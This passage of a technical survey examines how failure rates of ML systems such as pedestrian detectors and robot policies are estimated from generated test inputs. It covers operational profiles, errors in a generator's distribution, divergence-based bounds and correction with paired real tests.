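| Synthetic, dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

In the square, the failures lie near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common, so weighting raises the failure rate. On MNIST, weighting lowers it by almost two thirds because the classifier does better on the more common kinds of digit. On CIFAR-10, where the estimated profile is fairly flat, the weighted and unweighted rates are nearly equal.

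The published upper bounds for the first three datasets are only 0.05 to 0.35% above the means, and they don't follow from the formula as printed. For the square, the mean is 0.004891 and the stated variance is 0.000004, which should give a bound of about 0.0088. The published bound is 0.004899, which is the mean plus 1.96 times the variance. Perhaps the variance column actually contains standard deviations. Even then, such a tight bound depends on the doubtful independence assumption.

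For the two image datasets, Zhao and colleagues built the cells in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, with 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They decoded images from each cell, made small random changes to the pixels, and used multilevel splitting to estimate how often the classifier then failed. The estimated failure rates therefore describe slightly altered images, which may explain why they exceed the ordinary test error rates. They apply to real use only if real images vary similarly.

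If each of the 8 coordinates runs from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, there are about 170 trillion cells, far too many to test. Zhao and colleagues tested the 170,000 most probable cells for MNIST and the 23,000 most probable for CIFAR-10. At their stated speeds, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. They suggest testing until the tested cells contain, for example, 99% of the profile's probability, and then assigning the remaining cells either a failure rate of 1 or the average rate of the tested cells.

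They don't report how much of the profile's probability lies in the cells they tested, and it could be very little. If the profile were standard normal in 8 dimensions, the 170,000 most probable cells would contain only about a millionth of the probability. Real digits form tighter clusters than that, so the true figure is probably much higher. But assuming a failure rate of 1 for the untested cells gives a useful bound only if those cells contain very little of the probability.

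The image results also have no upper bounds, and Zhao and colleagues left out the variances because the splitting method didn't provide one for each cell's failure rate. The 0.037 for MNIST is therefore a point estimate for the most probable cells and can't support a safety claim.

### From the most probable cells to a random sample

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, revised the method for images. They encode every available image, fit a density in the latent space, and give each image a weight wⱼ equal to its estimated share. They then pick k images at random, measure the failure rate λⱼ under small changes around each one, and compute the weighted average

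Σ wⱼλⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

This spreads the tests over all kinds of images in the data and gives a variance, which the earlier image experiments lacked. It also adds a seventh assumption, that the choice of images is the main source of uncertainty and that the errors in the density and the individual failure rates are negligible.

However, the weights appear to count the operational profile twice. If the images follow that profile, as the method assumes, random selection already picks common kinds of image more often, and weighting by density favours them again. In the running example, if the four regions have equal volume, this reduces the effective share of night/rain from 0.20 to 0.14 and the total from 0.00469 to 0.0034. A plain average over randomly chosen field images would be correct. Density weights would be suitable if the test points were spread evenly over the latent space.

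The variance formula divides by k − 1, as if all the images had similar weights. If a few weights dominate, the effective sample size is much smaller than k. With 1,000 images but an effective sample size of 50, the stated standard error would be about 4.5 times too small.

The MNIST results show how sensitive the weighted failure rate is to such choices. The two papers list identical training and test errors for the MNIST classifier, so they probably use the same network. The weighted failure rate was 0.037 in the first paper and 0.00047 in the second, 77 times lower. Between the two papers, Dong and colleagues changed the partition, the size of the pixel changes and how they selected images, and they don't separate the effects.

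They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the weighted failure rate from 32% to 10%. Which network is better depends on the operational profile, in this case how often users supply altered images rather than clean ones.

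Further trials used a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and tanks, and a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs. For the underwater vehicle, the encoder reduced each image from almost 200,000 numbers to eight. The reconstructed images kept the main objects and blurred the background. This is reasonable for recognising objects, but a profile built on those eight numbers may miss murky water or poor light if the encoder treats them as background.

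The paper ends with templates for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The templates list each assumption as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can reject the profile without rejecting the test results.

### Profiles that change after deployment

The operational profile of a fleet of autonomous vehicles changes with the seasons and as manufacturers sell cars in new cities. In *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) proposed an early scheme for updating this profile. All the vehicles report how often they meet each class of driving situation. The manufacturer adds the new counts to the old ones, recalculates the risk and runs more tests if the risk exceeds a limit.

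After t tests without a failure, the scheme estimates a class's failure rate as 1/(t + 2). If night/rain has 500 such tests and its share of operation rises from 0.05 to 0.20, its contribution to the risk quadruples, and the manufacturer needs about 2,000 failure-free tests in total to return it to its earlier level. The formula gives an average over possible failure rates, but the 95% upper bound is about three times as high.

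Adding new counts to old ones also makes the profile slow to reflect changes in operating conditions. If night/rain made up 5% of 10,000 earlier images and makes up 20% of 1,000 new ones, the combined share is only 6.4%. A safety claim is about the vehicles' future operation, which a figure based on their whole history may not represent. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the density from a continuous stream of data and adding a change-point detector, a statistical test for sudden shifts, but they don't test this in their experiments.

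More recent work treats reliability claims as temporary. Zhao recommends a dated profile with stated gaps, light monitoring between full test campaigns, and a list of changes that require a new assessment, such as new software, new users or a new definition of failure. This is a research agenda, and Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the framework as a whole.

Such a trigger can be calculated in advance from the region failure rates. Suppose the pedestrian detector's overall failure probability must not exceed 0.006. Each percentage point that moves from day/clear to night/rain adds about 0.0002 to that probability, so the share of night/rain can grow from 0.20 to about 0.266 before the detector exceeds the limit. With 1,000 independent field images, that rise is about five standard errors and easy to detect. With 100 images it is only 1.6 standard errors, so the monitor could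 easily miss it. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Twelve independent monthly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

Some current methods avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) assesses a driving monitor within one fixed slice of operation, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version. Salako and Muhammad assume a stable profile within the slice and acknowledge that independence between successive decisions is approximate at best. Such a slice serves as a region, and a claim about the vehicle's overall operation still requires an estimate of how often it operates in each slice.

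## How errors in the generator's distribution change the estimate

The operational total of 0.00469 assumes that the detector fails equally often on real and generated images from the same region. Let rᵢ be its failure rate on real images from region i. The true total is then Σ uᵢrᵢ, and it differs from the generator's total, Σ vᵢpᵢ, by

Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)pᵢ + Σ uᵢ(rᵢ − pᵢ).

Replacing the latent shares with operational shares removes the first sum, which is 0.00313 in the running example. The second sum remains even if the tester knows the operational shares exactly.

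A generator can give a whole region the wrong share, and only this error contributes to the first sum. Within a region, it may also produce the right kinds of image in the wrong proportions, never produce some kinds, or produce images that look different from real ones or have wrong labels. These three errors make rᵢ differ from pᵢ, so reweighting the regions can't correct them. Wrong proportions make a failure rate unreliable, but they don't invalidate a failure that DiffTilt confirms on the real system.

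### Wrong shares between regions

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a generator's class shares can drift from the intended ones in *Calibrating generative flows through regional probability matching*. They trained generators on CIFAR-10 by flow matching, which trains a network to move random noise gradually towards images. Each of the ten classes should have made up 10% of the output, but only 6.92% of the images from the standard method were trucks. The total variation distance between the generated and intended class shares, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, was 0.097, so nearly a tenth of the images would have had to change class to match the target.

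The paper's own method gives each part of the noise the same probability as a matching group of training images, which raised the truck share to 9.13%. When the most common class was meant to be 100 times as common as the rarest, the method cut the distance from 0.096 to 0.049. On balanced data, it achieved a distance of only 0.083.

More accurate class shares didn't guarantee good coverage within the classes. Two versions of the method had almost identical share errors, 0.0502 and 0.0504, but scored 0.694 and 0.565 on how much of the real variety in the three rarest classes they reproduced. Each version had three training runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

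### Light and heavy rain at night

Suppose that 90% of the generated night/rain images show light rain, where the detector's failure rate is 0.005, and 10% show heavy rain, where it is 0.155. The region failure rate is

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.155 = 0.02.

If half of the real images from rainy nights show heavy rain, the rate is

0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.155 = 0.08.

Night/rain makes up 0.20 of operation, so its contribution to the total rises from 0.004 to 0.016. This raises the operational total from 0.00469 to about 0.0167, or from one missed pedestrian in 213 to one in 60, even though the original estimate used the correct share for night/rain.

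Generating more tests would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. With 100,000 night/rain images, the 95% interval would run from about 0.019 to 0.021. Monitoring the four operational shares wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the total failure probability must stay below 0.006, an increase in heavy rain from 10% to just over 14% of rainy-night images would be enough to break the limit.

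Let ρ be the real frequency of a kind of image inside the region, divided by its generated frequency. In the example, ρ is 0.56 for light rain and 5 for heavy rain. The error rᵢ − pᵢ is the covariance between ρ and the failure rate across the generated images. It is zero if the generated frequencies are right, or if the detector fails equally often on every kind of image in the region. Otherwise it can't exceed the standard deviation of ρ times the standard deviation of the failure rate. In the example, these standard deviations are 1.33 and 0.045, and their product is 0.06, which equals the error, 0.08 − 0.02.

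*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in business simulators. The simulator stores one average outcome for each combination of an observed state and an action, such as a vending machine's stock and the next order. The outcome also depends on an unobserved variable, such as demand, which the simulator has averaged out. If demand shifts, the stored averages become wrong even though the observed states look the same. Parikh and colleagues also prove that data from a running system can't reveal a change in combinations that the system never reaches.

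### Why the latent density need not record frequency

Developers choose a standard normal latent density for convenience before training. Training then shapes the generator so that draws from this density produce something like the training data. At best, the share of latent probability for each kind of output matches that kind's frequency in the training data, including any weights the developers applied. Huang and colleagues used the same 45,000 photographs to represent both a balanced collection and one with a 100 to 1 ratio by changing only the weights. Developers normally balance the training data, which changes the latent shares too.

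The arbitrariness of a generator's distribution is easier to see when the generator is written by hand. In *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017) generated Captchas, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They drew the number of letters, the letters and the rendering settings uniformly from chosen ranges. Such ranges can cover the possibilities well, but a uniform distribution gives little information about how often a website uses each setting.

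Some image generators produce a latent vector with one network and decode it with another. The vectors they produce may also differ from those of real images. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) measures this mismatch, and its size varies between models.

Truncation changes the frequencies again after training. Suppose one coordinate of StyleGAN's intermediate vector follows a bell curve, and heavy rain appears when it is more than two standard deviations above its average. Truncation with ψ = 0.5 halves the coordinate's distance from the average, so the coordinate must be more than four standard deviations above the average before truncation to produce heavy rain. Heavy rain then appears in one image in 32,000 instead of one in 44.

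Truncation can make images more believable, which gives testers a reason to use it. In the MNIST search by Merabishvili and colleagues, people accepted 11 of 25 borderline images without truncation and 20 of 25 with ψ = 0.6. But the accepted images were also more alike, as their average perceptual distance fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Guidance in diffusion models involves a similar trade-off between fidelity and diversity.

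### Conditions that the generator never produces

Reweighting can't correct for a condition the generator never produces, because the generated images contain no failures from that condition to reweight. Suppose 1% of real rainy-night images show a pedestrian behind an umbrella, the generator never draws umbrellas, and the detector misses all of these people. The true night/rain failure rate rises from 0.02 to 0.0298 and the true operational total from 0.00469 to 0.00665, but the results on generated images don't change.

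Rare conditions are the most likely to be missing from the generator's distribution. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) points out that any finite dataset contains few examples from the tails of a distribution, which makes the tails hard to learn. Generators also often capture the tails less well than the data would allow. According to *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (the family that includes StyleGAN) can produce very realistic images but tend to under-represent uncommon ones.

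Realism scores don't reveal that a generator is missing a condition. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes a test that started with the same eight CIFAR-10 classes in a real and a synthetic collection, then added trucks to the real collection only. The realism score stayed stable because every synthetic image still resembled a real one, while the coverage score fell as the number of trucks grew. A tester should therefore check coverage separately, though this works only if the real images include the missing condition.

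### Images that look different or have the wrong label

A generator could produce every kind of input at the right frequency and still give the wrong failure rate, because the tested network reacts to details that people ignore. Le and colleagues trained networks to read Captchas they had generated, and the network for Wikipedia's style read 93.6% of new generated Captchas correctly. Changing the spacing between letters by one pixel reduced this to 65.2%, and adding faint noise reduced it to 24.0%. The network read almost none of 500 real Wikipedia Captchas correctly.

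The Captcha network thus failed on 6.4% of generated inputs but nearly 100% of real ones. The gap is probably smaller for a pedestrian detector trained on real photographs, since the Captcha network had learned only from generated images. Le and colleagues later made the generator produce more variation than real Captchas have and retrained the networks. Recognition rose to 81% for real Wikipedia Captchas and 42% for Facebook's. However, the broader generator still wouldn't accurately show how often each distortion occurs in real Captchas.

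The estimate of 0.155 could also be wrong if generated heavy rain lacks the glare and spray of real rain, even when the generator produces heavy rain at the right frequency. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that a nominal rainfall intensity isn't enough to show that simulated rain is suitable for testing a driving system's perception. Testers also need to know how much the simulated rain differs from real rain and whether the difference changes their conclusions.

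As with the unrecognisable digits, wrong labels create false failures. If 1% of the generated night/rain images no longer show the labelled pedestrian, the measured failure rate will be about 0.03 instead of 0.02. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) counts a failure as evidence about a classifier's quality only if people can recognise the image as valid.

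How often labels fail depends heavily on the task. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language and diffusion models to modify existing images. People found that 299 of 300 modified classification images kept their label. For driving images, they found the road preserved in 98.9% of cases and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 84.6%. The pedestrian figure comes from 13 usable answers, so the 95% interval for the rate of lost pedestrians runs from 2% to 45%. Even 2% is about as large as the failure rate the tester wants to measure.

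### How far a distance measure limits the failure rate

A tester might hope to derive a safety bound from the measured distance between the real and generated distributions. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that the two distributions never match exactly, and that any statistical test will detect the difference if it has enough samples. The tester therefore needs to know how large the distance is and how much error it allows in the estimated failure probability.

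Let a be the failure probability under the generator and b the failure probability in operation, and suppose a is one in a million. For now, assume that failure depends only on the input, so the same inputs fail under both distributions.

The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Failure is one such event, so

b ≤ a + d.

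With d = 0.05, the bound is 0.050001, of which the failure rate measured with the generator contributes only 0.000001. The real failure rate could be that high, because the real inputs could match the generated ones except for 5% that always cause failure. Testing about 60 independent real inputs without a failure would give the same bound at 95% confidence.

The chi-squared divergence uses the density ratio ρ(x), now the real density of any input x divided by its generated density. It is the average of ρ² over generated inputs, minus 1. As in importance sampling, the real failure probability is the average of Fρ over generated inputs, where F is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-square values, so

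b = E[Fρ] ≤ √E[F²] · √E[ρ²] = √(a(1 + χ²)).

With χ² = 1, this gives about 0.0014. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) proves the same inequality. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, give a slightly sharper one:

b ≤ a + √(a(1 − a)χ²).

The sharper bound of 0.0010 comes from sorting all inputs into two groups, here passes and failures, which can't increase the divergence. With a divergence of 1, failures can be 1,000 times as common in operation as in the generator's output. The definition of the divergence needs checking before values are compared, because *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) includes a factor of one half, so its 0.5 corresponds to 1 here.

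A limit on the density ratio itself is far more useful. If no kind of input is more than three times as common in operation as under the generator, then

b = E[Fρ] ≤ 3a,

or three in a million.

| Assumption | Largest real failure probability when a = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence of 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 0.0014, or 0.0010 with the sharper bound |
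| Density ratio of at most 3 | 0.000003 |

The Rényi divergences connect the last two rows. They form a family with an order α above 1, and a higher order penalises large density ratios more heavily. A lemma in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), rearranged, gives

b ≤ (a · exp(D))^((α − 1)/α),

where D is the divergence of order α. Order 2 gives the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, with its square root of a. As α grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound becomes a times the largest density ratio. With exp(D) = 3, the bound is 0.0017 at order 2, 0.000011 at order 10 and 0.000003 in the limit.

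These stronger bounds depend on an assumption that is easy to overlook. As Aigner-Horev and colleagues' definitions make explicit, an event with probability zero under the model keeps probability zero in every distribution that the bound covers. A finite density ratio therefore assumes that the umbrellas don't exist. Another result from Liu and colleagues can make room for exceptions:

b ≤ γa + E_γ.

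Here E_γ is the total amount by which the real probability exceeds γ times the generated probability. A condition that the generator never produces adds its full share of real inputs to E_γ. If missing conditions make up one in 100,000 real inputs and everything else has a density ratio of at most 3, the bound is 0.000013, of which the missing conditions contribute 0.00001.

### Narrower assumptions give tighter bounds

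Bounds that allow any change in the distribution must cover changes concentrated on the failures. A tester who knows what kind of error to expect can get a tighter bound. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, study how much a rare event's probability changes when a parameter of the distribution changes slightly. They call the standard variance-based bound "rather useless" for rare events because, as the probability shrinks, the relative change the bound allows grows in proportion to one over the square root of the probability.

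Suppose the only error in the generator's distribution is a small shift in the mean of one standard normal latent coordinate. For a failure probability of one in a million, the variance-based bound on the relative change is 1,000 times the shift, while Dupuis and colleagues' bound is √(2 ln 10⁶), or about 5.3, times the shift. If the detector fails when the coordinate exceeds 4.75, the actual relative change is about 4.95 times the shift, so a shift of 0.01 changes the failure probability by about 5%.

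The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026), the largest failure probability within a given Wasserstein distance equals the original probability of a neighbourhood around the failure set. In the one-dimensional example, extending the failure set from 4.75 down to 4.25 raises the probability from one in a million to about 11 in a million. This method allows for inputs that the generator never produced, as long as they are close enough to ones it did. It is harder to apply to umbrellas, because distance between pixels or latent vectors may have little to do with what makes a detector fail.

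### A small global error can be large inside a region

A generator that is close to reality overall can still be far off in a small region. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two distributions have total variation distance d, their distance inside a region is at most 2d divided by the region's share of the probability. A global error of 0.01 could therefore become an error of up to 0.4 in a region with a share of 0.05.

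The factor of 2 is unnecessary if the tester divides by s, the larger of the region's two shares. For any set of inputs in the region, the distribution with the larger share gives a conditional probability that exceeds the other distribution's by at most d/s, because dividing the other distribution's probability by s instead of its own smaller share does not increase the result.

The rain example reaches this limit. After reweighting, night/rain has the correct share of 0.20, but heavy rain makes up 10% of it instead of 50%. The reweighted distribution therefore differs from reality by 0.4 inside night/rain and by only 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08 overall. The difference inside the region is 1/0.20 = 5 times as large as the overall difference. If only rain intensity differs, the distance measures give the following bounds on the region's real failure rate, which is 0.08.

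| Measure inside night/rain | Value | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| Largest density ratio | 5 | 0.10 |

Distance measures are more useful for regions where failures are fairly common. The bounds there are loose but could still guide a decision, unlike those for a failure rate of one in a million.

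### Finer regions and sparser data

The generator produces the wrong mix of light and heavy rain within the night/rain region. Splitting the region into light and heavy rain makes this an error in the shares of two regions, which reweighting can correct. Each new region has an operational share of 0.10, and with these weights the total is the correct 0.0167.

Finer regions require more field data. With 1,000 independent field images, adding the extra region raises the relative error in the total from the estimated shares from 5% to about 9%. This increase is worth accepting because the original total was 72% too low. But if the tester divides the 200 field images from rainy nights among 100 smaller regions, each region gets two images on average, and each estimated share has a relative error of about 70%. The new regions also have to be tested, and the tails that generators learn poorly also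 have the fewest field images.

The covariance formula suggests making a split only if the failure rate differs markedly between the parts and the generator may have their proportions wrong. Rain intensity meets both conditions. The generator may also have the proportions of parked-car colours badly wrong, but splitting on colour would waste data if the detector performs equally well beside every colour. Generated tests are well suited to finding which attributes affect the failure rate, since the tester can produce as many images of each kind as needed.

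No split corrects for unrealistic rain, and a new region for umbrellas would still need real tests.

### Three readings of a region's failure rate

A failure rate of 0.02 for night/rain can be read as a property of the generator, meaning that the detector fails on 2% of the night/rain images this generator produces with these sampling settings. To support this reading, the tester has to sample the images correctly, check their labels and attach a confidence bound, but needs no field data. This is enough to find weak regions or check whether a software update has made the detector worse on the same images.

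The estimate can also be a conditional claim that the detector will miss 2% of pedestrians on real rainy nights if those nights have the same mix of conditions as the generated ones and the detector reacts to real and generated images in the same way. The tester then has to state these assumptions and show how the estimate changes when they fail. For example, a report could give a range from 0.02 to 0.08 for a heavy-rain share between 10% and 50%. Someone with local weather data and images could then use the value for their own city. A limit on the density ratio also gives a conditional claim, and the tester should explain why the limit is plausible.

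An operational rate is the fraction of pedestrians that the detector misses on real rainy nights, stated without assumptions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly defines the probability of failure as the long-run fraction of wrong responses when inputs arrive with their actual frequencies. It calls a careful description of those frequencies a key requirement for defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For night/rain, the tester needs field data on the mix of conditions inside the region and evidence that no important condition is missing. An overall rate across regions also requires each region's share of real operation.

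The tester must also show that generated and real images cause failures about equally often, and any difference must be small compared with the failure rate. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 generated scenes in a real vehicle and found 89% agreement in the tested system's results. That is encouraging for early testing, but the 11% disagreement is more than five times the 2% failure rate that the detector's tester wants to confirm.

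## Checking and correcting generated estimates with real tests

Even with an 11% disagreement between real and generated tests, the two failure rates can be nearly equal. This happens when the detector fails on only the generated image about as often as it fails on only the real one. A tester can measure any remaining difference between the rates with paired tests, which run the same condition once with a real input and once with its generated counterpart, and use it to correct the generated estimate.

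Paired tests need a real input for every pair. Evaluators can also check generated results against a large collection of real inputs without pairing them.

### Generated records for small groups

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes 3S Testing, which generates rows of a table instead of images. A row might list a person's age, occupation and marital status, and the tested model might predict the person's income. The generator, CTGAN, is a generative adversarial network designed for tables. It trains on the real test set, then produces extra rows for groups with few members. This approach relies on the generator learning relationships from the whole table that also hold in the small group.

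To check the estimates, the researchers set aside large reference sets of real data. A typical split had 2,100 rows for testing and 19,600 for reference. For groups defined by two features, such as race and sex, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 11.90 percentage points, compared with 20.29 points when using the real test rows alone. The smaller error is still about six times the night/rain failure rate of 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

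The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the choice of generator. In a comparison on five racial groups, CTGAN's estimates were within about 3 points of the reference for four groups. Its estimate for the second largest group was 17.6 points off, even though the spread was only 0.3 points. A normalizing flow was 16 to 27 points off for all five groups. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real data, a common measure of distance between distributions, was 0.09, compared with 0.03 for CTGAN. A generator can therefore look nearly as good by such a measure and still be far worse for testing.

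In another experiment, researchers trained the prediction models and the generator on prostate cancer records from US patients, then estimated the models' accuracy on UK patients. They took the distribution of a few features from the UK data and generated the rest of each record using relationships learned from the US data. The average error in estimated accuracy was 0.023 with this synthetic data, compared with 0.258 with unmodified US test data and 0.180 with US data resampled to match the UK features.

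This resembles replacing latent shares with operational shares, and it needs a similar assumption, that patients who match on the known features are otherwise alike in both countries. Van Breugel and colleagues found that matching on a single feature wasn't enough. They also balanced both samples so that half the patients had died, although 94% of the original US patients survived, so the experiment leaves out any difference in death rates between the countries.

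To measure uncertainty, 3S Testing trains several generators from different random starting weights and reports the average estimate plus or minus two standard deviations. Over five datasets, these intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals from the real test data and contained the reference value more often. For groups with fewer than ten real rows, the intervals widened to 0.1 to 0.2, so the tester can see that more data is needed.

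The spread in estimates from different generators measures only the errors that differ between generators. If the shared training data contain too little heavy rain, ten generators will all produce too little, and their estimates can agree closely while all being too low.

The experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures in images. They use tables with at most a few dozen columns, and the tested models make errors often enough for a reference set to reveal a bad estimate. If a model failed once in 100,000 rows, a reference set of 19,600 rows would probably contain no failures.

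### Do generated failures match real ones?

A generated estimate can match the real total failure rate but be wrong about how much each cause contributes. Suppose the detector's real failure rate in night/rain is 0.02, of which headlight glare causes 0.015 and umbrellas cause 0.005. If the generated tests give 0.005 for glare and 0.015 for umbrellas, the totals agree. But if glare becomes twice as common, the real rate rises to 0.035, while the generated tests predict 0.025.

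*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such mismatches in robotics. A world model takes a robot's camera image and planned movement and generates the images that should follow. The robot's control network, called a policy, uses those images to plan the next movement, and the process repeats until the task ends. Developers use world models to estimate how often a policy succeeds without using a real robot.

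The largest experiment compared seven world models with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator used as the reference. It covered 20 tasks for two-armed robots and five policies, with 50 reference runs for each combination, or 5,000 in total. Two experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. They also recorded the task stage at which each failure happened. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the reference runs from the same starting scenes to see how much the results vary by chance.

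| Measure | Seven world models | Repeated reference runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the frequency of each failure type | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation of success rates across policies | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of failure-type frequencies | −0.10 to 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Correlation of failure-stage frequencies | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |

The world model with the highest correlation for success rates (0.60) had a correlation of only 0.05 for failure stages. In one block-sorting task, 66% of a policy's reference runs failed while grasping the small block and 16% failed while placing a block. A world model's estimates were 6% and 46%, which would lead a developer to work on the wrong skill.

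None of the seven models matched the success rates closely, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a model that did would also get the failure types right. Other simulators can track success rates better. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success rates. However, correlation doesn't measure whether the rates are equal, so a simulator that halved every policy's failure rate would still have a correlation of 1.

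The benchmark also includes 60 pairs of nearly identical RoboTwin scenes in which a small change in an object's position, angle or size sharply changed the success rate. The world models underestimated the change in success rate in 95.2% of comparisons. For example, when a bottle was rotated another 20 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Each rate comes from only ten runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such large errors. A tester who relied on these models would underestimate how quickly a policy fails outside familiar conditions.

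For a real humanoid robot performing two tasks, six world models gave estimates of how often each type of failure occurs that were off by 9 to 24 percentage points on average. The robot's policies succeeded in only 28 to 78% of real runs, so this is again evidence about common failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a way to fix world models that are insensitive to failure, but some of the main gains it reports were measured on runs that were also in the training data.

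### Correcting the average with paired tests

Prediction-powered inference uses an imperfect generator without assuming its results are accurate. According to *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 for studies in which real measurements are hard to collect but a model can easily predict them. In testing, the generated result serves as the prediction.

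For a given condition, let Y be 1 if the real test fails and 0 otherwise, and let F be the same for its generated counterpart. The tester runs n paired tests and generates inputs for N further conditions. The estimate of the real failure rate is

r̂ = (average of F over the N conditions) + (average of Y − F over the n pairs).

The first average has the generator's bias, and the second estimates that bias and removes it. Since the expected value of F cancels, the estimate is unbiased however bad the generator is. Its variance is

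Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n.

The first term becomes negligible with enough generated tests. An estimate from real tests alone has variance Var(Y)/n, so the generator helps only if Y − F varies less than Y. For rare failures, Var(Y) is close to the real failure rate, and Var(Y − F) is close to the disagreement rate, the fraction of pairs in which one test fails and the other passes. The generated tests must therefore disagree with the real ones less often than the real ones fail. With 11% disagreement and a 2% failure rate, the corrected estimate would need more than five times as many real tests as an estimate from real tests alone to reach the same variance.

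For example, suppose a second sensor in the cars logs a short description of every encounter with a pedestrian on a rainy night, including the rain intensity, the street lighting and the pedestrian's distance. The tester generates an image from each of 100,000 descriptions, and the detector fails on 2,700 of the images, a failure rate of 0.027. For 2,000 other randomly chosen encounters, the tester also obtains the full recording and checks the detector's real result.

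| | Generated test fails | Generated test passes |
|---|---|---|
| Real test fails | 40 | 20 |
| Real test passes | 10 | 1,930 |

The correction is (20 − 10)/2,000 = 0.005, so the estimated failure rate is 0.032, with a standard error of 0.0028. Counting the 60 real failures alone gives 0.030, with a standard error of 0.0038. Matching the combined estimate's precision that way would take about 3,750 real tests.

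Using the generator reduces the number of real tests needed by almost half because only 30 pairs disagree. If 70 pairs disagreed and the numbers of real and generated failures stayed the same, the combined estimate would be less precise than the plain count.

### The conditions must come from real operation

The formula is unbiased only if the N extra conditions and the n pairs are all drawn from the distribution the claim is about. Drawing the extra images from the latent density would break this rule. In the heavy-rain example, if every real test agreed with its generated counterpart, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.02, when the true value is 0.08.

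With logged conditions, the correction can deal with all four errors described earlier. The logs supply the right mix of conditions, and the pairs reveal unrealistic images and wrong labels. The correction can also account for objects the generator leaves out, such as umbrellas, because it includes the difference when the real test fails and its generated counterpart passes. This works only if umbrellas appear among the pairs, and a condition that occurs once in 100,000 encounters probably won't.

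Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply prediction-powered inference to robot arms and call their method SureSim. Their guarantee needs three conditions:

1. The environments are independent draws from the distribution of interest.
2. The tester chooses at random which of them get a real trial.
3. The score has known limits, such as 0 and 1.

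The rule that turns a real environment into a simulated one should also stay fixed. If the tester adjusts the generator until it reproduces the paired results, those pairs will understate the bias. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* notes that earlier methods require the tester to fix the predictor in advance or train it on separate data.

SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials, unlike those based on a standard error. For each candidate value of the true mean, the method simulates a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the mean is different. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The method rejects every candidate for which the money reaches 1/α, and the interval covers the remaining values.

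### What SureSim saved

In the real experiments, a robot arm had to pick up and put down about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Badithela and colleagues made a 3D model of each object from one photograph and repeated the trials in a physics simulator. They scored each attempt between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. Each analysis used 60 paired evaluations and 90% confidence intervals.

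| Tested policy | Average real score | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
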